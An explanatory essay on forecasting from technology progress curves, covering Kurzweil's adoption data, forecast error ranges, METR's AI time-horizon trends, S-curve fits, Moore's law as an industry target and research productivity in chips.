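| Technology | Kurzweil's start | Years | Start of public sale or service | Years |
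|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 | 1878 | 33 |
| Radio | 1897 | 31 | 1920 | 8 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 | 1941 | 11 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 | 1975 | 16 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 | 1983 | 13 |
| Web | 1991 | 7 | 1991 | 7 |

Kurzweil counts adoption of radio and television from early inventions and demonstrations, but adoption of the personal computer and mobile phone from when products were on sale. If the same starting rule is used for all six technologies, the telephone is slow and the other five show no clear trend. Counting from the first demonstration in every case would not restore his pattern, because the first call on a handheld mobile phone was in 1973, which raises the mobile phone's adoption time to 23 years. The Web also had an advantage over radio because many of its first users already had a computer and a telephone line.

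Broader data do support faster adoption. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries had adopted the newer technologies sooner after their invention. This is better evidence than six American examples, though it concerns how quickly inventions spread between countries, not how often new ones appear.

Kurzweil's own figures imply much slower acceleration than he claims. Adoption time fell from 35 years for the telephone to 7 for the Web, a fivefold drop over 115 years. It therefore halved about every 50 years, whereas he says the pace of change doubles every ten years.

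## Extending a curve and stating its error

A forecast from a progress curve needs a range as well as a central value. Forecasters can estimate that range by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from a past date, using only the data available then, and comparing them with what happened. A close fit to past data doesn't supply the range, because people choose the curve after seeing the data.

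### Testing forecasts on the past

The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a past date and fit the growth law only to the data from before it.
2. Forecast the later years without changing the law or its constants.
3. Record each error as a ratio, so that forecasting $50 for a price that turned out to be $100 counts as an error of a factor of two. Repeat from every other possible date.
4. Fit the law to all the data, extend it, and base the range on the errors recorded for the same number of years ahead.

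Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested forecasts made by extending past cost trends. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from computer memory to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The records covered 8 to 79 years. For each forecast, they took the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over only six years of data and carried it forward from the latest cost. If a product's cost had fallen from $100 to $50 in five years, for example, the forecast for five years later was $25. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, up to 20 years ahead.

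The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though fewer records were long enough to test this.

The selection of technologies probably makes the errors look too small. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They judged this from complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The cost of nuclear electricity rose about 14 percent a year in their data, so someone who had expected it to fall would have made a large error that isn't in the results.

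*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six growth laws on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production, gave the best forecasts. Moore's law, in the loose sense of exponential improvement with time, was close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

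One of the six laws, proposed by Nordhaus, combines time and cumulative production. It fitted the earlier data well, but its errors on the held-back years were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Its extra constant had fitted noise, and a forecaster who checked only the fit to the earlier data would have missed this.

Moore's and Wright's laws performed alike because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every product, which makes the two laws coincide. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested them again on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even with the advantage of using real production figures for the years being forecast. Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out booms and slumps and looks much like a time trend.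 Moore's law is more convenient for forecasting the cost in a particular year because it doesn't require a separate forecast of production.

### How the error grows with time

Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and the random shocks have a standard deviation of K. If K is 0.2, a typical shock moves the cost by about 20 percent.

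Shocks in this model are permanent, so a forecast starts from the latest cost. A straight line fitted to a semi-log graph instead treats a bad year as temporary. Nagy and colleagues fitted such lines, and their forecast for solar electricity drops sharply in its first year because solar power had recently become more expensive and the forecast returned at once to the old trend.

The error in a forecast τ years ahead has two parts. One is the sum of τ future shocks, which has a variance of K²τ if the shocks are independent. The other comes from estimating μ. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast repeats any mistake in it τ times, which multiplies the variance by τ². Together these give

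variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose K is 0.2 and the forecaster has 20 yearly changes to work from. Five years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (5 + 25/20) = 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which is 0.98 in logarithms, or a factor of e^0.98 ≈ 2.7. For a forecast price of $50, the range is about $19 to $133. Twenty years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (20 + 20) = 1.6, and the range is a factor of 12 each way.

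These ranges are too narrow because real shocks are not independent. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, the average squared error was about twice what the formula predicts. They got a good match by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next, with a carry-over constant of 0.63. In the example, this change widens the range to a factor of 3.6 at five years and 29 at twenty.

K also varies widely between technologies. It was 0.02 for American milk, 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Technologies that improved faster were generally noisier. With K at 0.38 and independent shocks, the twenty-year range in the example becomes a factor of about 110 each way. But DRAM's average rate of improvement implies an 8,100-fold drop in cost over twenty years. Even the pessimistic end of the range is a 70-fold drop, so the forecast would still be useful to someone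 designing a computer.

Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar panel prices. Panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10 percent a year. They estimated about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. For 2024, their method implies a central forecast of 27 cents in 2013 money, with a 95 percent range from about 6 cents to $1.24. By the end of that year, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for about 10 cents a watt, or less than 8 cents in 2013 money, which is near the bottom of the range.

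### Curves through several paradigms

Each record in these tests follows one product, usually for less than 40 years, and the formula assumes constant drift and noise. A curve like Kurzweil's joins several technologies and covers more than a century. Farmer and Lafond note that computers have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over about 50 years or less.

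A new paradigm can change the drift. By Nordhaus's estimates, the logarithm of the cost of computing fell by 0.23 a year from 1975 to 1985 and by 0.76 a year over the following decade. Suppose the difference between the average rate over the forecast period and the past rate has a standard deviation of 0.1 a year. This is modest compared with the change between those two decades, but it adds (0.1τ)² to the variance. The table shows the 95 percent range for K = 0.2 and m = 20, as a factor by which to multiply or divide the central forecast.

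| Assumption | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks, constant drift | 2.7 | 12 |
| Shocks that partly carry over, constant drift | 3.6 | 29 |
| Independent shocks, drift that may change | 4.0 | about 100 |

More years of data would narrow the ranges in the first two rows but would narrow the third much less, because most of its width comes from a paradigm that doesn't exist yet, and the computing record has only a handful of past cases to compare it with. Kurzweil's formula overstated the growth in computing per dollar between 2005 and 2023 by a factor of about 20. An error of that size would be unremarkable given the ranges in the lower two rows, but Kurzweil forecast a date without a range.

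### Which years to fit

The choice of years can matter as much as the growth law. A good example is the "time horizon" of AI systems, a measure from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how it works. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. It times professional engineers on each task and averages the successful attempts, or uses an expert's estimate where it has no good timings, as for 29 percent of the tasks. AI systems then try the same tasks several times. For each system, METR fits a curve of the form

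log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success and t the time the task takes a person. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. It also gave three doubling times for the best models, each using data from a different starting year. The last column below projects the 320-minute horizon one year ahead at each doubling time.

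| Data from | Doubling time | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 onward | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 onward | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

The forecasts differ almost fivefold after a year, although all three assume exponential growth and start from the same model. A range calculated from the scatter around any one line would leave out this disagreement.

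Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the window of past data from 4 yearly changes to 16. But a long window helps only if the underlying rate is steady. METR's doubling times get shorter with each later starting year, which suggests that growth sped up, and in that case old data would make the forecast too slow. The most recent window avoids this problem but contains fewer models, so a few unusually good ones can change its slope.

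In March 2026 METR published a correction, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Lowering the starting value by the full 20 percent reduces the three forecasts to about 15, 30 and 74 hours, a much smaller change than switching windows makes.

METR also said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. All three forecasts in the table exceed 16 hours, so METR would need longer tasks to check any of them properly.

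The last model on METR's chart is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, added in May 2026. METR evaluated an early version in March, four months after the release of Opus 4.5, and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. The three doubling times implied horizons of 8, 10 and 14 hours for that date. The projection from the shortest window came closest, but this is only one model, and its horizon is at the edge of what METR can measure. In June, METR published figures for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not consider them robust.

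The unit may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a model in which difficulty for an AI need not rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. They repeatedly held back a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on those, and the model did better than a version of METR's method on all twelve of their scoring measures. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. They don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons, but they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could become flat or steep again for longer tasks.

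### Why early data don't reveal the limit

Forecasters still use growth curves widely, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies by Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023). But the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about its limit, so fitting one to early data is a poor way to find out when growth will slow. For example, one logistic curve has a limit of 10,000 and nearly doubles every year at the start. A second has a limit of 100, and its other two constants are chosen to match the first curve over years 0 to 5.

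| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 31.9 | 929 |
| Limit of 100 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 16.6 | 29.9 | 95 |

The curves stay within 7 percent of each other for the first six readings, even though one limit is a hundred times the other. With yearly shocks of 20 percent, a forecaster could not tell them apart, but five years later they differ tenfold. If the higher limit is correct, the forecaster can rule out the lower one in year 7, when performance reaches 126. If the lower limit is correct, the slowdown becomes obvious only around the halfway point, when most of the exponential growth is over.

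Ge, Bastani and Bastani (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per year is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025. If the curve is right, growth has been slowing since then. METR had fitted an S-curve to its earlier data and found an inflection point far in the future.

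Ge and colleagues also fitted a more complex curve, which multiplies one S-curve for basic language models by another for reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps. Its inflection points were in November 2024 and June 2026. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Similar data therefore gave very different slowdown dates, depending on the curve fitted.

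Part of the disagreement comes from how each group measured errors. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts the same for an early model as for a recent one. Ge and colleagues fitted their single S-curve by minimising errors in minutes. Early models, with horizons of seconds or a few minutes, therefore hardly affect the curve, and a handful of models from 2024 and 2025 determine its shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with METR's curve unfair, and say their aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast.

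Their S-curve was also fragile. A logistic curve reaches half its limit at its inflection point, which their fit placed in mid-2025. The best models then had horizons of roughly 100 minutes by METR's figures at the time, so the fitted limit must have been a little over three hours. In METR's January table, published shortly before the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 was already above five hours, though on a revised set of tasks. Claude Mythos later reached about five times the fitted limit.

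Engineering knowledge can reveal a limit that the curve doesn't show. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) covers American coal plants from 1882 to 2006. The earliest plants turned less than 3 percent of the energy in coal into electricity. Average efficiency rose more than tenfold over the first 80 years, then stayed at 32 to 34 percent for about half a century.

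The physics of the steam cycle limits current designs to about 46 percent efficiency, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other parts leave about 0.7 of that, or 32 percent. An engineer could have made a similar calculation while the curve was still rising, but it would not have been a complete forecast, because average efficiency in Europe and Japan continued to improve. American operators had apparently reached the point where a more efficient plant cost more to build than it saved in coal.

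The cost of building the plants fell from 1902 to 1970 and then, in a reversal no S-curve would have predicted, rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls.

### How long a trend is likely to last

Alexander argues that people who expect AI progress to level off usually have no good reason to expect it soon. He agrees that every exponential ends, but says forecasters often predict the end too early. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and official energy forecasters kept predicting that solar power growth would stall. His favourite example is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted.

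He thinks the best method is to understand the process behind a trend, as an epidemiologist can estimate how many people are left to infect. If nobody understands the process, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + t) of lasting at least another t years. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote in 2026, so the chance of at least another two years is 7/9, or 78 percent. He argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some worrying level should either present a model of AI progress or explain why they don't accept Lindy's law as the default.

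The best reply accepts the law and asks when the trend began. Alexander himself says the clock should start at the last change in the trend's shape. METR's doubling times suggest that progress sped up around 2024, which would make the current trend about two years old and give it a 50 percent chance of ending within two more. If the clock starts with modern deep learning in 2010, the chance is only 11 percent. Lindy's law can't settle which date is right. (The end of the trend need not be a slowdown, either, since the last change was apparently an acceleration.)

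The law also assumes that we come across a trend at a random point in its life. People usually start to discuss a trend after it has been running for some time, so a famous trend may be closer to its end than the law implies. Alexander's three examples have a similar problem, because all three trends outlasted a forecast. Coal-plant efficiency had been rising for almost 80 years by 1960 and stopped rising almost immediately afterward, although Lindy's law would have given it an even chance of rising for another 80.

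Both those who expect the trend to continue and those who expect it to end need to justify their forecasts. By Alexander's own formula, a seven-year-old trend has only an even chance of lasting another seven years, so anyone who forecasts a level of AI that is seven years away on the current trend needs a better argument than Lindy's law. But he is right that we can't tell when this exponential will end just from knowing that exponentials do end. A sceptic who wants to give a date needs something like the 46 percent limit on steam plants. Ge and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own model. They expect progress to level off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and say that only knowledge of the field can show whether one is likely.

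## What keeps a trend going

A graph of computing power against time does not explain why computing improved. The same line could result from companies working toward an agreed target, growing research budgets, growing sales, or a property of small circuits that engineers in any society would have exploited. Several of these explanations may be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about what happens if conditions change.

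| What keeps the trend going | If research funding stops growing | If demand stops growing | If shared targets disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared expectations | Little change while firms trust the target | Little change while firms trust the target | Firms fall out of step and progress slows |
| Research effort | Each doubling takes longer than the last | Progress slows once sales can't pay for more research | Little change |
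| Production experience | Little direct change | Costs fall more slowly | Little change |
| The technology itself | Growth stays exponential, perhaps at a lower rate | Growth stays exponential, perhaps at a lower rate | Little change |
| Nothing in the economy | No change | No change | No change |

Kevin Kelly argues that the trend is mainly a property of the technology itself. Steve Jurvetson calls computing progress "exogenous to the economy", meaning its causes lie outside the economy. The bottom row shows what that would imply.

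### How a forecast became a target

Moore's law began as an observation about cost. The historian Cyrus Mody writes in *Moore's Regula* (2017) that Moore noticed in 1965 that the most profitable number of components on a chip had doubled about every year since 1959, and predicted that this would continue for ten more years. Moore changed the doubling time to two years in 1975. He later told Ethan Mollick (2006), then a doctoral student at MIT, that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around the new forecast.

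By the 1990s companies were planning around Moore's Law. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, Mody explains why they needed a common target. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and different firms supply the tools and materials for each. A machine that prints finer lines is of little use until other firms have the masks and chemicals to go with it. Chip makers had also given up much of their long-range research. Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor, and the rest of the industry gradually left basic research to suppliers, universities and governments. None of these organisations could see everything the others were doing.

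The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, gave them a target in a series of roadmaps that began in the early 1990s. An international version followed at the end of the decade. The process worked roughly like this:

1. Experts from across the industry extended the past trend to set a date for each future generation of chips.
2. They worked out what every manufacturing step would have to achieve by that date, such as the width of the finest lines.
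3. They marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so that suppliers, universities and funding agencies knew where research was needed.
4. Suppliers prepared their products for that date because they expected their customers and competitors to be ready then.
5. When the new chips arrived on time, they added another point to the trend, and the next roadmap extended it.

Each participant had a reason to keep to the schedule as long as the others did. A supplier that finished late would lose its customers, and one that finished early would have few buyers until the rest caught up. Mody writes that even chief executives were largely locked in, because they believed everyone else was. He compares Moore's law to economics, which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called "an engine, not a camera", meaning that economists help to create the markets they describe.

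MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, accepts that technology can follow persistent patterns but objects to calling them "natural". He draws on economists who think a firm facing deep uncertainty can't calculate its most profitable choice and has to rely on rules of thumb. Moore's law works well as such a rule. A chip maker can't know what its research will produce, but it can use the law to make a good guess at what its rivals will be selling in two years. Moore eventually accepted this view of his law. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

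Before there were roadmaps, competition had a similar effect. Mollick describes the race around 1980 to sell the first 64K memory chips, which held about 64,000 bits. American firms tried to use techniques meant for the next generation of chips and ran into delays. In earlier years this would only have postponed the 64K chip, but Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years before most American firms. Production costs fell quickly as output grew, so latecomers had to match low prices while their costs were still high. A firm could therefore lose money by being too ambitious as well as by being too slow.

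The Japanese government paid about $250 million, or 40 percent of the cost, of a joint research programme that brought five Japanese companies level with their American rivals. Mollick thinks Moore's curve would have slowed without the competition that followed.

Companies could also change the pace deliberately. According to The Technium, Moore said that once the industry recognised it was introducing a new manufacturing process every three years, firms moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of one another. IBM similarly decided to aim for faster growth in disk density. These cases show that a target can affect the pace, but a more ambitious target usually came with more money, so they don't isolate the effect of belief.

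### Growth before the roadmaps

Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, suggested that Moore's law was only "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil replied that computing had grown exponentially since long before the integrated circuit, so the chip industry's goals could not have caused that growth.

Kurzweil is right that the roadmaps can't explain the whole trend. The fast growth in Nordhaus's data began around 1945, about twenty years before Moore's article, so belief in Moore's law can't have started it. But that lead is much shorter than the six or seven decades Kurzweil's graph suggests. His argument also leaves research money and demand as possible causes. The US Army paid for ENIAC, and American military and space programmes bought almost all of the first integrated circuits.

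Kelly adds further examples in The Technium. Hard disks began improving exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves of the falling cost of reading DNA, reviewers said they knew of no evidence for such a trend. Kelly also points out that technologies improve at different rates in the same economy. By his figures, processor power doubled every 21 months and memory density every 16, although both industries had similar engineers and investors. He concludes that the shape of the curve comes from the physics of making things smaller, while money and law affect only the slope.

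Kelly's main argument against self-fulfilling expectations has not held up well. He asked in 2009 why solar panels and batteries had not improved like chips if belief was enough, since investors would have welcomed such progress. But Farmer and Lafond's data show that solar prices were already falling exponentially, and they fell much further after governments, first in Germany and later in China, subsidised demand. Kelly can still point out that solar panels never improved as fast as chips, despite the enthusiasm and public money.

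Kelly also considers the line for chips too straight to have come from a chaotic market. Part of that straightness comes from the choice of which chips to plot. Mollick found that Moore's 1975 graph includes no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that hardly any products of those years came close to the limit of what factories could make. Leaving them out was reasonable for a graph of manufacturing capability. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in two popular articles as a measure of circuit complexity in general, and readers saw nearly twenty years of unbroken growth. Mollick argues that until about 1980 Moore's law was a series of different laws, each adjusted to the industry of its time.

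To separate the explanations, we would need cases in which only one condition changed. Coordination is the easiest condition to examine. The chip industry published its last international roadmap in 2016, yet the price-performance of AI chips kept rising quickly in Epoch AI's data for 2023 to 2025. This is weak evidence that progress doesn't depend on a detailed industry-wide plan, because a successor roadmap exists, and only three companies still make the most advanced processors, so they and their suppliers can coordinate directly.

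Kelly tests the role of research effort by imagining that the Soviet Union won the Cold War and that microelectronics developed under a worldwide communist economy. Progress might have been slower, he writes, but chips would still have improved exponentially "as constant linear effort is applied". The real Soviet industry largely copied Western chips, so its history isn't evidence either way. If Kelly is right, a constant number of researchers should be able to keep a curve straight on a semi-log graph.

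### Eighteen times as many researchers

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested almost exactly this claim. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity is constant, a constant number of researchers will produce steady exponential growth, and more researchers will produce faster growth.

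For chips, they assumed a growth rate of 35 percent a year since 1971, which corresponds to the number of transistors doubling every two years. They measured research effort from the R&D spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers worldwide. Because some of these firms made many other products, they used patents to estimate how much of the spending went to semiconductors. They then divided the spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree.

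Dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired, called the effective number of researchers. This prevents rising salaries from looking like extra effort. It also gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as firms pay them less.

The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate of chip density stayed about the same. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year (Bloom et al., *American Economic Review*, 2020).

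The exact number depends on which spending counts:

| R&D spending counted | Rise in research effort, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Only the share that matches each firm's semiconductor patents | 8-fold |
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| All spending by chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and newer specialised firms | 26-fold |
| Intel alone | 347-fold |

The Intel figure is weak evidence about the industry, because Intel was a young company that did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. A more serious problem is that the data may leave out research by early firms that have since disappeared, in which case effort rose less than it seems to have. Bloom and colleagues tried to reduce this error by including forgotten firms such as Fairchild. They also note that useful discoveries from other fields would make chip research look more productive, so such discoveries can't explain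 the decline in its productivity.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring researchers' output in doublings of chip density. It discusses an earlier draft, in which the number of researchers needed for a doubling rose 25-fold, and assumes that chips had become 32 million times denser since 1970. On that assumption, the next doubling adds 32 million times as many transistors as the first did, so it is hardly surprising that it takes 25 times as many people. Measured by transistors added, each researcher achieved over a million times more.

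This is a fair criticism of the word "productivity", and Bloom and colleagues partly accept it. They say a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But their measure is the right one for a progress curve, because a line on a semi-log graph stays straight only if the percentage growth stays the same.

We can use their figures to estimate what would have happened to the line without the extra researchers. From 1971 to 2014, density doubled about 21.5 times, a rise of roughly three million-fold. Suppose ideas get harder to find as density, D, increases, so that

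growth rate = constant × effort/D^b

Effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so D^b must also have risen 18-fold, which makes b about 0.19. Kelly's constant effort would therefore not have kept the trend going. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the growth rate would have fallen as chips improved, and the curve would have bent steadily downward on a semi-log graph. By 2014, density would have risen only about 1,100-fold, or about ten doublings, and the next doubling would have taken about eight years.

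The estimate assumes that 18 times as many researchers did 18 times as much useful work. If they often duplicated one another's work, and useful effort rose only with the square root of their number, constant effort would have given about 13 doublings. Either way, most of the three-million-fold rise depended on the growth in research.

The usual graph doesn't show any of this, because it plots performance, not the cost of achieving it. Even a graph of price-performance may not show the rise in research spending, because companies spread that spending over the chips they sell. If research spending and the number of chips sold both grow 18-fold, the research cost per chip stays the same. If sales stop growing, companies have to charge more or cut research. A steady trend can therefore depend on continued sales growth.

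Those who believe in successive paradigms could point out that all the data since 1971 concern integrated circuits, and argue that a new technology might make discoveries easy again. Bloom and colleagues considered a similar objection for the whole American economy, in which new products replace old ones all the time. Research effort there rose 23-fold after the 1930s and research productivity fell 41-fold, so new kinds of product did not prevent an overall decline. Research productivity in computing could still recover, but this evidence makes a recovery hard to assume.

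### Experience and time in wartime factories

Sales may also improve a technology directly, because workers and managers learn from making it. But the forecasting studies found that production usually rises over time, so price records can't separate the effect of production from the effect of time. Falling costs can also increase production, because cheaper products attract more buyers, and a graph of costs and production would look much the same whichever caused the other.

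*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) used American military production in the Second World War as a natural experiment. The armed forces ordered equipment because they needed it at the front, not because it had become cheaper. Production of many items also rose steeply and then fell, so experience stopped growing in step with time.

Their question comes down to the two constants in an equation of this form:

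log(cost) = a − b × log(experience) − c × time

Experience means cumulative production, b measures its effect, and c measures the improvement from time alone. Suppose a factory builds 100 vehicles a month for ten months and then 10 a month for another ten, so that its experience grows only from 1,000 vehicles to 1,100 in the second period. If costs keep falling as fast as before, time must be responsible, but if they almost stop falling, experience is the better explanation.

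One example is an armoured car made by Ford. Production began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling. The cost therefore could not have depended only on how many cars Ford made each month.

Lafond and colleagues collected three sets of data:

- 152 monthly series of labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles
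- the overall change in unit cost for more than 500 military products
- indexes of contract prices in ten categories

They also estimated how many units factories had built before the records began, because leaving out earlier production would exaggerate the growth in experience.

Experience and time each accounted for about half of the average fall in costs. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also attributes the fall to both "in roughly similar proportions". Higher demand therefore lowered costs, but only by about half as much as it would have if experience explained the whole decline.

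Products varied widely around the average, and while some became much cheaper with experience, others hardly did. An earlier study of the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped growing when the plant scaled down production, a pattern that current output explains better than accumulated experience does. Lafond and colleagues found that this pattern did not hold across their larger dataset.

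"Experience" and "time" also each cover several causes. If a company does more research on a product as it makes more of it, the resulting gain is counted under experience. Time includes anything that improved production of every item at once, such as better machine tools or a better-trained workforce. The war itself probably caused some of those improvements, so the half that the study assigns to time did not necessarily come from outside the economy.

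The same split, if it held for a modern product, would let us estimate the effect of a change in demand. If the product's cost were falling by 20 percent a year while production grew exponentially, and production then levelled off, experience would grow by a smaller percentage each year and the yearly fall in cost would slow from 20 percent toward about 11 percent. Nobody has shown that the split holds for chips, which differ greatly from armoured cars.

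### Is computing progress independent of the economy?

Most dips in progress during the Great Depression, the world wars or later recessions would be too small to see on Jurvetson's graph, so the lack of obvious dips is only weak support for his claim. At the graph's average growth rate, a complete halt of two years would have left the next machines a factor of 2.1 below the trend, about a sixth of a hundredfold step on the vertical axis. The early machines are scattered far more widely than that.

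The timing of the largest change in the record, the wartime break in Nordhaus's data, is hard to explain if the economy and government spending had no influence. New technology was necessary too, and a few researchers had begun experimenting with electronic calculation before military funding arrived. But vacuum tubes had been on sale for decades by the time of the war. Governments then suddenly needed gunnery tables and broken codes, and were willing to pay for machines that no company had thought worth building.

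Larry Roberts, who designed the early internet, told The Technium that the cost of sending data halved every 79 months until about 1993 and every 12 months afterward. He attributed the faster decline to deregulation and competition as well as optical fibre. Because these changes happened at the same time, comparing the two periods can't show how much deregulation alone contributed.

Jurvetson also says that computing is the reason for economic growth. If it is, and if a richer economy spends more on computing research, then computing progress and economic growth depend on each other. Kurzweil's equations also make progress depend on the resources society puts into computing.

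Developing recent chips has taken much more money. Nvidia reported R&D spending of $1.3 billion in the financial year ending January 2016 and $12.9 billion in the year ending January 2025. Even if graduate pay rose by half over that period, the effective number of researchers rose more than sixfold. Yet Epoch AI's figures show price-performance growing at a steady rate since 2016, with no acceleration in 2023–2025. Some of Nvidia's spending went into software, networking and other products, and relying on a single fast-growing firm exaggerates the trend, as it does with Intel in the older data.

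Factories have also become more expensive. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, spent about $41 billion on plant and equipment in 2025, four times as much as in 2016. In January 2026 it announced a budget of $52–56 billion for that year. TSMC is adding capacity because it expects customers to buy AI chips, and it would have little reason to add more if they stopped buying them.

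A weaker version of Jurvetson's claim, that a brief slump may have little effect on the curve, is reasonable because chip companies plan their research years ahead and often continue it through a recession. But he advises businesses to plan on another twenty years of the trend. If research effort has to grow as it did between 1971 and 2014, the trend will require nearly four times as many researchers by the end of that period as today. If it has to grow as fast as Nvidia's R&D spending has since 2016, that spending would reach about $2 trillion a year.

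## Whether a trend shows that change is inevitable

Many people read a long, straight progress curve as proof that nobody can stop technology. Steve Jurvetson's advice to plan on another twenty years of the computing trend comes close to this, because it treats the trend as something that will happen to businesses whatever they do. This way of reading a curve runs four claims together:

1. The trend has held.
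2. It will continue.
3. No one could stop it.
4. Society must adapt to it.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Computing per dollar could stall next year after rising for eighty years. It could rise for another twenty years because the people able to stop it don't want to. And even if nobody could stop cameras and chips from getting cheaper, a city could still decide whether its police may use them to recognise faces. A graph is direct evidence only for the first claim, and the later ones need further support.

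| Step | What it needs besides the graph |
|---|---|
| From "has held" to "will continue" | The causes of the trend will last, and no limit is close |
| From "will continue" to "no one could stop it" | No government or company, or group of them, could remove those causes even if it wanted to |
| From "no one could stop it" to "society must adapt" | The technology has the same effects however people use, tax or restrict it |

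Technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it, combines the last two claims. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill gives a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. In an essay in that collection, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued, according to a blog review also titled *Does Technology Drive History?*, that only a law-like link between technology and its social effects should be called determinism, and that such a strict theory of history would be implausible. *Technology and the Production of Difference* notes that few historians of technology are determinists, but that the view is more common outside universities.

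Determinism doesn't guarantee growth. According to a Hoover Institution essay on the coming end of Moore's law, people can only wait for a new source of technological change if the determinists are right, but they can help bring one about if incentives matter.

### Kurzweil's hand on the plug

Kurzweil writes that once we see computing as one example of the law of accelerating returns, "we can confidently predict its continuation". His confidence comes from the law, so the forecast is only as reliable as the claim that all evolutionary processes speed up exponentially.

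He comes closest to the third claim in a passage about the first half of this century. He writes that progress will become too fast for people to follow and will get out of their control, and that they will lose the "illusion" that they have a hand "on the plug".

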